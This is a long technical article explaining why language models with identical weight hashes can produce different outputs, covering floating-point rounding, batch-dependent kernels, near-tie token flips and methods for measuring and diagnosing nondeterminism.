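# Why identical model weights give different outputs, and what a weight hash guarantees

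## What a weight hash fixes, and how rounding changes an output

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and its output depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Anyone with a copy of the weight files can run the model, and a copy with a few altered numbers looks just like the original. Developers therefore identify a set of weights by a *weight hash*, a short fingerprint that is computed from the stored bits and changes if any of them changes.

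A company that sells access to a model can show an auditor the hash of the weights on its servers. If the auditor holds the same weights, confirms that the hash matches, and sends the same prompt to both copies, the two answers may still differ.

Identical weights can give different outputs for the same prompt, even if nobody cheats, no hardware fails and both computers follow a rule with no randomness. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order varies with the hardware, the software and what else the server is processing. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) found that 69% of a small model's answers changed in wording when one GPU (the type of processor that runs most language models) handled prompts four at a time instead of one at a time.

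### What goes into an output

A hash function turns a string of bits of any length into a string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, expects that for the hash functions it approves, nobody can feasibly construct an input that yields a given output or find two inputs that share an output. Another definition in NIST's glossary adds that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result. For practical purposes, matching hashes therefore prove that two files are identical. Differing hashes show that the files differ but not by how much, since flipping one bit changes the hash as completely as substituting an unrelated model.

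Publishers often hash more than the weights. In a signing format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, the publisher lists every file of a model with its hash and signs the list. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that hashes its weights with SHA-256 once, at startup, and reuses that hash for every later answer. A verifier compares the hash with the expected one.

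The units that a tokenizer produces are *tokens*: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, often a few thousand long, and computes a score for every token $i$ in the vocabulary:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights for token $i$, and $b_i$ is one further weight. The scores $z_i$ are the *logits*. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-support program with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. *Greedy decoding*, or temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit, which here is the first.

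The alternative is sampling. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.637 picks the first token, a draw from there up to 0.839 picks the second, and so on. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose starting value, the seed, determines every number it produces. With the same seed, two computers make the same draws, and they pick the same tokens if their probabilities agree.

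All this fits into one expression:

$$y = F(W, x, s, E)$$

The output $y$ depends on the weights $W$, the input $x$, the seed $s$ and the *execution environment* $E$, which covers everything else that can affect the result: hardware, software libraries, settings, how several GPUs divide the work, the other requests in progress, and the intermediate values that a server keeps from earlier steps. Hydari and Iqbal similarly point out that generation, even with sampling, is a deterministic function once the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the random state and the numerical environment are all fixed.

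The hash fixes $W$, and the prompt and seed are easy to record and send. $E$ is harder to record because much of it changes without anyone deciding to change it, and a customer can see little of it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested which parts of $E$ must match for two runs to be *bitwise identical*, meaning equal in every bit. These include the GPU model, the versions of the software stack, the number format and the routine that handles it, the number of GPUs that share each layer, and the number of requests in progress at once.

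### Floating-point numbers and their formats

A computer stores a fractional number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which together represent $\pm 1.f \times 2^{e}$, a binary version of scientific notation. The exponent bits determine how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits $f$ determine how many significant digits it keeps. With $m$ mantissa bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are $2^{k-m}$ apart, so the gap doubles at each power of two.

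| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Gap between neighbours from 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000001 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | about 0.0078 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2 |

BF16 matters most here because so many models run in it. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalogue of number formats, describes it as the upper half of an FP32 number, so it keeps the range of FP32 in half the memory but is less precise. It came out of practice at Google Brain and is not in IEEE 754-2019, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic. The two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, save more memory and give up more precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and the values passed between layers, and E5M2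 for gradients in training.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates rounding loss by storing 1.00012 in three formats. FP32 is off by about 0.00000004, while FP16 and BF16 both round the number to exactly 1.

A weight hash does not determine which number format a server computes in. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that model hubs distribute one set of files. The serving software converts the weights when it loads them. Depending on a default or a flag, one machine may run them in BF16 and another in FP16, and both can truthfully report the same file hash.

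### Why the order of addition matters

Take decimal numbers with three significant digits, and round after every addition. Then

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230$$

because 1234 rounds down to 1230, twice. But

$$1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

because the two fours first make 8, and 1238 rounds up. The numbers are the same and so is the rounding rule. Only the grouping has changed. Ordinary addition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference, and floating-point addition is not.

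The same thing happens in binary. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1.0 comes in earlier, each small number added to it is rounded away and the total stays at 1. FP32 gives the same total in either order for these three numbers, but order still changes the last bits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The number of possible totals grows quickly with the number of terms. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different totals.

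A language model's computation consists mostly of sums. Each logit in the formula above is a sum of products, one for every number in $h$. In TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model that Du and colleagues use, $h$ has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The final matrix multiplication alone is 32,000 sums of 2,048 terms each, or about 65 million products for every output token. The 22 layers before it have their own matrix multiplications, and each layer works on the rounded results of the previous one. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, also uses long sums, as does the step that rescales values between layers.

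The program that carries out one such operation on a GPU is called a *kernel*, and the part of it that adds many numbers into one is called a *reduction*. A kernel rarely adds from left to right. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 108 cores that work in parallel, and a fast kernel is designed to keep them all busy. To add 100 numbers, it might use one core to add them all, or five cores to add twenty each and then combine the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they can round differently.

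The A100's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices, add eight BF16 products to a running total in one step, and an instruction chains two of these steps. Cankaya explains that the hardware fixes this part of the addition order, while software decides the order at every level above it.

Tensor cores mostly limit the effect of addition order by keeping the running total in FP32 even when the inputs are BF16, but storing that total as BF16 can enlarge a tiny difference. For example, two orders of addition might give 10.031249 and 10.031251. The nearest BF16 values are 10 and 10.0625, and the midpoint between them is 10.03125. The first total therefore rounds down to 10 and the second rounds up to 10.0625, so a difference of 0.000002 becomes 0.0625. Most totals are not this close to a midpoint, but with millions of sums per token, some will be.

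### How a last-bit difference becomes a different sentence

Rounding usually doesn't change the output, because the top token's logit leads by much more than a rounding step or two. Across 18,689 positions in Khan and Kumar R's reference texts, the median gap between the top two logits was 3.12. The output can change at a *near-tie*, where the two highest logits are so close that rounding can swap their order.

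Du and colleagues give the exact condition. Let $z$ be the logits on one system and $\hat z$ the logits on another, and let $a$ be the leading token on the first system. Some other token $v$ overtakes it when

$$[\hat z(v) - z(v)] - [\hat z(a) - z(a)] > z(a) - z(v)$$

The left side is how much $v$ gains on $a$ through rounding, and the right side is $a$'s original lead. Suppose $a$ is at 12.0625 and $v$ is at 12, one BF16 step apart. If only $a$ changes on the second system, losing a step, the two tie at 12, and the software breaks the tie by convention, typically choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If $a$ loses a step and $v$ gains one, they swap values.

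Coarse formats make exact ties common. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 lie 0.125 apart, so a gap between two of them is either zero or at least 0.125. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no gaps between zero and the first step of the grid. In Khan and Kumar R's texts, exact ties made up 1.5% of all positions but 39% of the positions where two versions first diverged. When Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama in BF16 and in FP16, 30 of the 59 prompts with differing outputs diverged at an exact BF16 tie. Steps where the token flipped differed from steps where it held in the size of the top token's lead, while the rounding error built up in the layers was about as large in both.

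Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at one such point for two runs of the same model on the same question. In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the logit lead of "know" works out to 0.125 in the first run, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and disappears in the second.

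The model computes each token from all the text before it, so once two systems choose different tokens, they compute every later token from different inputs. Thinking Machines asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman many times at temperature 0. Every completion was the same for 102 tokens, up to the place of birth, where some continued with "Queens, New York" and others with "New York City". In Du and colleagues' test, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs ended at different lengths, in one case 236 tokens apart. One token can matter a good deal when the text is a command to other software. For example, Hydari and Iqbal's support program either looks up an order or escalates the case, depending on which word comes first.

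Rounding can also change the output of seeded sampling when the random draw falls near a boundary between two tokens, even if the two leading tokens aren't close. If the first logit in the toy example drops by one BF16 step, from 2.5 to 2.484375, the first token's probability falls from 0.637 to 0.633. With the same seed and weights, a draw of 0.635 then selects the second token instead of the first.

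When the two outputs differ, neither can be assumed to be the correct one. Ordinary BF16 decoding, which processes one token per pass, is the conventional method, but it was no closer to the exact answer than a faster method that scores several tokens per pass. Khan and Kumar R compared both with a version of the model that computes in FP32. Ordinary decoding chose a different top token from FP32 at 34 of 5,380 positions, and the faster method did so at 24.

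### Four properties that go by the name "deterministic"

People who say that a model is deterministic may mean any of four things, and a system can have one without the next.

**Run-to-run determinism** means that repeating exactly the same computation on the same system gives bitwise identical results. Most GPU kernels for language models have this property. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results every time. The exceptions are kernels in which several cores add to one total in whatever order they finish. Run-to-run determinism does not guarantee matching outputs when the number format changes. Du and colleagues got identical outputs whenever they repeated a BF16 run, but BF16 and FP16 agreed on only 41 of 100 mathematics prompts.

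**Batch invariance** means that a request gets the same result whatever other requests the server processes with it. A run-to-run deterministic server can lack it, because many kernels split their sums differently when the batch, the group of requests in progress together, changes size. Such a server looks random to a customer, who can't reproduce the other customers' requests in the batch. *BlockLock* (2026), a design for reproducible serving, states as a contract that a request's logits stay bitwise identical at every step whichever compatible requests accompany it. The contract applies to a fixed deployment and doesn't cover a second machine with a different setup.

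**Identity across hardware** is what the auditor at the start was hoping for, at least if the auditor's GPU is a different model from the company's. The difficulty comes from the GPU model, not the individual card. Cankaya rented A100s from two hosting companies, in two different mountings, and their outputs matched bit for bit. Different GPU models have tensor cores that group additions differently, and they approximate functions such as the exponential in different ways. Chips can also handle the same number format differently. The value 1000 is too large for FP8 E4M3, so some chips store 448, the largest value available, and others store a marker for "not a number". The specification permits both, according to Vasilev. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a statistical way of checking outputs, accepts a plain equality test only where the model, the software and the device are all held fixed.

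**Getting the same answer** is a much weaker property than getting the same bits, but it is enough for many users, such as a student who asks for the capital of France and does not care about the wording. It is not enough for a scheme like *EigenAI* (2026), which settles disputes over an output by running the model again and testing whether the results are equal. In 192 cases where Khan and Kumar R's outputs to a multiple-choice question differed in wording and both named an option, the option changed in 2. Du and colleagues found that 58% of TinyLlama's answers to mathematics problems reached the same final number in BF16 and FP16, while 41% matched token for token. When the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-3B was given programming problems, 26% of its programs had the same text in both formats, and 98% gave the same result on the tests.

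How reliable this is depends on the task and the model. On mathematics problems with the same Qwen model, 19 answers in 100 switched between right and wrong when the format changed from BF16 to FP16. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the overall scores were almost the same, at 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16.

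## Measuring how much the outputs vary

Finding out which of these four properties a system has requires running it more than once and comparing the results. A good measurement holds the weights $W$, the input $x$ and the seed $s$ fixed, and changes one part of the execution environment $E$ at a time.

### The procedure

1. Check the weight hash on every machine, save the prompt as token IDs (each token's number in the vocabulary), and write down the seed. Begin with greedy decoding, where the seed has no effect.
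2. Run the prompts again with nothing changed, once on the same running server and once after restarting it.
3. Change one part of the environment, such as the batch size or the GPU model, and run the prompts again.
4. Compare the bits of the logits, the position of the first differing token, the final answers and the overall score.

Without the second step, nobody can tell whether a difference in the third step comes from the factor that changed. Xu and Chen (2026) needed this step in *What Does a Harness Repair?* when their cloud account ran out of money halfway through an experiment and they had to move to another GPU of the same type. They reran 900 calls for each of three models, and every token matched, so they could use the results from both GPUs.

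Restarts need their own check because some software chooses a kernel by timing several on the local GPU and keeping the fastest, and that choice can change after a restart. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a search twice on a single GPU. The second search picked a different kernel for one of nine matrix shapes, because timing noise can change the ranking of kernels with nearly equal speeds. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counts how many decisions change between two servers started with identical flags. Even a plain rerun on a busy server is not an exact repeat, because the requests arrive in a different order. *Exact on Paper* (2026) uses this variation as its baseline, sending the same requests in a new order and counting what changes.

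Each comparison in the fourth step misses some differences that the previous one detects. Logits can change without changing any token, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares both token probabilities and texts across repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues found probabilities more useful than accuracy for comparing hardware. The probability of the top token varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards in nearly every test, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. For final answers, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) uses a disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which a serving program's prediction differs from a reference program's. This rate includes changes that cancel out in an overall score.

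### Comparing logits after the texts split

Once two outputs differ, the runs compute from different inputs, so their logits are comparable only up to and including the first differing token. If two 1,000-token outputs first differ at token 103, only 103 positions can be compared.

*Teacher forcing* avoids the problem by feeding a model a fixed sequence of tokens and reading the logits at every position, whichever token the model would have picked there. The experimenter saves the tokens from one run, feeds them to both systems and compares the logits position by position. All 1,000 positions are then usable, so the experimenter can measure how much the logits differ and count the positions where the top token changes.

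Feeding all the tokens in one pass is fast, but it is a different computation from generating them one at a time. Thinking Machines point out that an attention kernel may split its sum differently when it reads stored values for earlier tokens. Forced logits can therefore differ from those of the original run, even on the same machine. To learn what happened during generation, an experimenter should feed the tokens in one at a time, or at least check that the two methods agree.

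For *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran the same model files on a Mac and a small Qualcomm development board to see whether tests on a desktop computer can predict how a model will behave on a drone. Some answers differed. To rule out differences in how the two machines prepared the prompt, the researchers fed identical saved token IDs to both and compared the logits for the answer letters. The two machines still gave different answers, and on all 40 questions tested for each model, the board's answer from the saved tokens matched the one it had generated normally.

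### Five experiments

The simplest experiment repeats one prompt on one server. Thinking Machines sent the Feynman prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. The completions first diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. Nearly all of the variation therefore arose later. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

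Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Their headline figures, variation of up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in output length, are standard deviations, so the gaps between the highest and lowest results were larger. The accuracy figure, 9.15 points, comes from a reasoning model (one that writes out a long derivation before it answers) running in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. With 12 scores, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst differed by at least 17.5 points, which on this test is at least six problems.

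Scores on a 30-problem test are imprecise, though, because each answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though 99.6% of its outputs diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations. Divergence depended heavily on the number format. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does not write long derivations, 90.2% of the MATH500 outputs diverged in BF16, 37.6% in FP16 and 1.8% in FP32.

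Xu and Chen tested whether changing the GPU changes a study's conclusions as well as its outputs. They ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which other researchers had tuned on data about ageing, on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The two GPUs have the same chip architecture, and both runs used the same software and requests and a batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in 57.6% of the 36,080 calls in the main test and 58.2% of those in a smaller set. The accuracy of every configuration stayed within one percentage point.

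Before collecting the data, the researchers fixed rules for turning the results into verdicts, such as whether one setting is meaningfully less accurate than another. They recomputed nine of these verdicts from the second GPU's outputs, and all nine came out the same. They also computed 95% confidence intervals for 54 differences in accuracy between the GPUs. Two intervals excluded zero, and chance alone would produce two or three. This is good evidence for the study's conclusions, but it covers only one model and two closely related GPUs.

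Outputs can also vary when the GPU stays the same and only the software that drives it changes. *JET* (Ding, 2026) ran the same program on one RTX 4090 through CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface, and through Vulkan, an interface that works with several manufacturers' chips. For each of three models, the switch changed 16, 12 and 14 choices on 570 multiple-choice questions. JET made each choice by using teacher forcing to compute the probability of every listed answer and picking the most probable one, without generating any text. The 2% to 3% of choices that changed therefore show how rounding affects a single decision, without the added effect of differences in earlier generated text.

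In Michelson and colleagues' experiment, the models also gave very short answers, a single letter from A to G, but the two machines had less in common. They used the same model file and prompts but different hardware and compiled software. Across 1,999 questions about drone missions, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave different answers on the two machines to 56 questions and LFM2 2.6B to 224, about one in nine. The experimenters then ran 20 of those questions for each model three more times on each machine. Each machine repeated its own answers every time, so every disagreement recurred.

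### How small chances add up over a long output

Ding's models changed 2% to 3% of their choices, while the tokens differed in 58% of Xu and Chen's calls. The set-ups are too different for a direct comparison, but output length probably explains much of the gap, because rounding can change a token at more points in a longer output.

Let $q$ be the chance that the two systems choose different tokens at any one position, given the same text so far. If the positions are independent, the systems agree on the first token with probability $1-q$, on the first two with probability $(1-q)^2$, and on all of the first $n$ with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that they have diverged by token $n$ is therefore

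$$P(\text{diverged by token } n) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Flip chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

If each token has a chance $q$ of flipping, half of all outputs have diverged after about $0.69/q$ tokens. When $q$ is one in 10,000, that is 6,900 tokens, so a short answer almost always comes out the same, but a reasoning model's 10,000-token derivation usually differs between runs.

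The share of positions where the two systems' top tokens differ under teacher forcing is an estimate of $q$. Khan and Kumar R counted 34 such positions in 5,380 between ordinary BF16 decoding and an FP32 version of the model, which gives a $q$ of about 0.006. At that rate, half of all outputs would diverge within 110 tokens.

Du and colleagues offer a rougher guide based on the size of the logit differences. They compute the root-mean-square change per logit,

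$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z \rVert}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their value was about 0.026. A flip becomes plausible where the top two logits are closer together than $\sigma$, so the share of such positions suggests how large $q$ might be. It is an approximation and not an upper limit, since a single logit can move much further than the average one.

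The independence assumption fails partly because the risk is concentrated at near-ties and is close to zero everywhere else. In the Feynman experiment, fewer than 8% of pairs matched over 1,000 tokens, which would require a constant $q$ of at least 0.0025. At that rate, about 23% of pairs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none of the 1,000 completions did. A more accurate formula, $1 - \prod_t (1-q_t)$, gives each position $t$ its own flip chance $q_t$, but then a measurement on one text does little to predict divergence on another.

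The flip chance per token also varies between prompts, so applying the simple formula to the average overestimates divergence. Suppose the chance is 0.0002 for half of the prompts and zero for the rest. The average is 0.0001, for which the formula predicts 63% divergence at 10,000 tokens. The true figure is 43%, because only the first half can diverge, and 86% of it does.

Repeated runs are not independent either. When Michelson and colleagues reran the changed questions, the same flips appeared each time. The reruns showed that the disagreements were stable but did not improve the estimate of how common they are. A better estimate of $q$ requires new prompts.

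### Differences that rounding did not cause

Llama 3.2's chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, normally inserts the current date into the prompt. Some of Cooper and colleagues' test runs continued past midnight, so runs meant to be identical received different input tokens. They report that up to 37.6% of prompts then appeared to diverge between GPUs in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence. Runs with different seeds also diverged, which is a warning sign because greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date for all the results they report. Comparing saved token IDs, as in the first step of the procedure, exposes such errors before anyone suspects the hardware.

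Two servers could hold exactly the same files, with matching weight hashes, and still compute logits from different weights. Xu and Chen describe this as another false alarm, in the model tuned on ageing data. Some models use a single matrix both to read tokens in and to compute the logits. This model's configuration specifies such a shared matrix, but its weight file stores a separate one for the logits. Older versions of vLLM, a widely used serving program, followed the configuration and discarded the stored matrix without warning, while the version that Xu and Chen used loads it.

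The size of the logit differences helps to distinguish such errors from rounding. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Sindiramutty (2026) measured how much changing the batch moved the logits. The effect was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are $2^3$ and $2^{13}$, exactly as expected, since FP16 has 3 more mantissa bits than BF16, and FP32 has 13 more than FP16. Repeating a suspicious comparison in FP32 should therefore almost eliminate a difference caused by rounding, while the effect of a wrong date or a missing matrix will stay about the same.

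A measurement can also miss real variation. Sindiramutty found that some input shapes give the same result at every batch size, so choosing the right sequence length was enough to bring the measured variation to zero. A server that passes a test with prompts of one length may still fail with prompts of other lengths.

### Whether stable averages make the variation harmless

In most of these experiments, many outputs changed but the benchmark score barely did, so anyone who relies mainly on a model's benchmark scores could reasonably argue that this variation doesn't matter.

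| What changed | Model or test | Changed outputs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type (Xu and Chen) | 1.7B model tuned on ageing data, 36,080 calls | 57.6% in at least one token | within 1 point |
| CUDA or Vulkan (Ding) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 14,042 questions | 2.3% of choices | 82.57% and 82.62% |
| Mac or board (Michelson and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1,999 questions | 2.8% of answers | 41.10% and 41.05% |
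| Mac or board (Michelson and colleagues) | LFM2 2.6B, 1,999 questions | 11.2% of answers | 69.30% and 68.30% |
| Serving shortcuts (*Exact on Paper*) | 3,380 questions | 28% to 31% of texts, 1.5% to 1.8% of graded results | within 1 point |

The scores hold steady because the changes cancel. If $b$ answers out of $N$ turn from right to wrong and $c$ turn from wrong to right, the score moves by only $(c-b)/N$, even though $(b+c)/N$ of the graded results have changed. Rounding doesn't favour correct answers, so $b$ and $c$ are usually similar. In the LFM2 test, the model answered 79 questions correctly only on the Mac and 59 only on the board, a net loss of 20. If each of those 138 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a net change of about 12 would be typical and 20 would not be surprising. Another 86 answers changed from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy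 scores.

When answers flip between right and wrong, the net change in the number correct grows roughly with the square root of the number of flips. That change becomes a smaller share of the total as the test gets longer, so scores vary less on large tests. Averaging over repeated samples also reduces the variation. For one reasoning model in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across hardware configurations fell from 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem to 0.4 points with 64.

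Even benchmark scores are not always stable. Scores from greedy decoding on 30 problems are not, and switching to a different serving program can also change scores. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites work by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which changing only the serving program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A difference that large may well involve more than rounding.

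The differences still matter to anyone who relies on a single output. A drone with the LFM2 model on board acts on one answer at a time, and for about one question in nine that answer depends on which of the two machines computed it. Probabilities can matter as much as choices, since software often acts only when a probability passes a threshold. Michelson and colleagues also used 100 questions to test a model that returns a probability for each option. The two machines chose the same option on 97 questions, but one option's probability differed by 0.17 between the machines, enough to move it past a threshold such as 0.5.

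Identical weights also give different outputs outside language models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, produces several candidates from one seed and ranks them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that running it with the same seed on different kinds of processor changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0% to 22.3% of predictions. In those cases, a laboratory that used only the top candidate would work from a different structure depending on its processor.

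A stable average score is also a poor check on how a provider runs its model. *Exact on Paper* tested seven serving shortcuts that would change nothing in exact arithmetic. They changed graded results about as often as reordering the requests did. Storing either the weights or the intermediate values from earlier tokens in FP8 doubled that rate, to about 3.4% of questions. Overall accuracy stayed within one point in every case, so an auditor who looked only at the score would have passed the FP8 servers too.

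## Finding the cause on a single server

If a server gives two different answers to the same prompt with the same software and settings, there are only a few possible causes. The easiest way to find the cause is to turn off the server's normal activities until its outputs repeat exactly, then restore them one at a time: handling other requests, processing prompts in pieces, reusing results from earlier requests, and restarting.

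### Repeating identical work

A stripped-down server handles one request at a time, in a fixed order, and reuses nothing from earlier requests. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran such servers on 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several steps. Ten combinations of model, number format and serving program ran each task twice with greedy decoding. None of the 800 repeats differed in any token or in any of the 277,280 log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities, which many servers report instead of logits), so even one difference in this test needs an explanation.

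Sometimes the cause is a measurement error. In llama.cpp, a serving program popular on personal computers, the last bits of the reported log-probabilities depend on the number of candidate tokens requested, so that number must be the same in both runs. Graders can also be random. Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, found that the checker for one instruction-following benchmark fills in missing arguments with random draws, so a grade can change even when the text doesn't. Scoring the saved outputs again exposes this.

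If the outputs themselves still differ, the likely cause is an *atomic addition*, in which several cores add to one total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on which data arrive from memory first, the clock frequency and the chip's temperature, so it can vary between otherwise identical runs.

Cankaya tested models from several families, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, in formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers, and found this kind of randomness only in some of the models with integer weights. Kernels for these models have to convert the integers back into fractional numbers, a step called dequantization, and a few of these kernels use atomic additions. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave identical results on every run when vLLM used a kernel called Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used another kernel, exllama, whose source code contains atomic additions, and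 the log-probabilities changed from run to run. Switching kernels and repeating the test is therefore a good way to confirm the diagnosis.

### Why concurrency is usually not the cause

A typical forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into logits, contains no atomic additions. For this reason, Thinking Machines reject what they call the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis as an explanation for variation in the forward pass, though they accept its two premises. The premises are that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and that the result of floating-point addition depends on order. Many people use this hypothesis to explain all variation at temperature 0.

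Programmers can avoid atomic additions with little loss of speed. If a kernel has 500 separate sums to compute, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If it has only a few, several cores can share a sum, and a final step adds their subtotals in a fixed order. The main exception in language models is a kernel that computes gradients for attention, which is used only in training.

Patodiya's 800 identical repeats support Thinking Machines' explanation. Thousands of threads ran concurrently in those tests too, so if the order in which threads finish were the usual cause, even a request sent alone would give varying outputs. The older hypothesis is right about exllama and a few other kernels. In other kernels, the order of addition depends only on how much work the server has, which varies.

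### How load changes the arithmetic

Ronan gave Qwen3-1.7B the same test twice on one running server, with greedy decoding. Only 32.0% of the outputs matched byte for byte, and 8.3% of the grades changed. Most of these differences came from how the server grouped requests. With 96 requests in progress at a time, freshly started servers differed on 4.7% to 6.1% of graded answers, but with one request at a time, every output was identical.

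Thinking Machines isolate the effect in a single operation. They multiply the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, then multiply all 2,048 rows of the first matrix by the second, and compare the two results for the first row. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect that result, yet the two versions differ by up to 1,669. The inputs exaggerate the difference because they produce terms of up to a million that nearly cancel. Each version gives the same result every time it runs.

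The difference comes from how a kernel divides the work. It splits the output matrix into *tiles* and assigns each tile to a core. The matrix has one row for each token the server is processing and one column for each number the layer produces. Suppose the layer produces 4,096 numbers and the tiles are 128 by 128. With 1,024 tokens, there are 8 × 32 = 256 tiles, enough to occupy all 108 cores of an A100, so each core can compute its sums from beginning to end. With eight tokens, there are only 32 tiles, which would leave 76 cores idle. To use more of them, the kernel may split each sum into three parts, which makes 96 pieces of work, and add the three subtotals at the end.

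Programmers call this way of dividing sums *split-K*, because K usually stands for the length of the sums. The same request gets three subtotals when the server is quiet and one running total when it is busy. Tile sizes also change with the batch, and a different tile size can use a different tensor-core instruction, with its own internal order of addition. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. A variant of split-K called stream-K cuts the sums of different tiles at different points, so even a request's position in the batch can affect its result.

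Kernels need to split attention more often. The server stores intermediate values of earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a *KV cache*. Processing one new token gives the GPU very little to do in parallel unless the kernel divides that cache among cores, a method called *split-KV*. With 1,000 stored tokens and four splits, each core handles 250 tokens. On a busier server, other requests already occupy most of the cores, so the kernel might use two splits of 500.

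*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces several such choices in working servers. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, sets its tile width and number of splits based on the batch. When several GPUs share a model, the method for adding their partial results depends on how many bytes they send for the batch. Changing only the load on SGLang, another serving program, changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

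Two kernels that look different can still produce identical outputs, though. In one of Xin and colleagues' comparisons, changing the tile width altered 31 of 32 log-probabilities. In another, 18 configurations of a different kernel matched the standard one bit for bit. The source code doesn't show which case applies, so an experimenter has to run the kernels.

Cankaya's version of the experiment keeps one request fixed and adds others to the batch. The fixed request's results often changed with the number of added requests but never with their text. Adjacent batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical bits because they led to the same kernel. During prompt processing, batch size stopped mattering above about 4,000 tokens, probably because one long prompt can fill the GPU. During generation, however, longer texts made it rarer for different batch sizes to give identical bits.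 A test that uses long prompts and checks only the first generated token can therefore miss the problem.

### Where the server cuts a request

A request can also get different sums when it is the only one on the server. The server first processes the prompt, either all at once or in a few large pieces (*prefill*), and then generates tokens one at a time (*decode*). The order in which the kernel adds numbers can depend on how this work is divided into passes.

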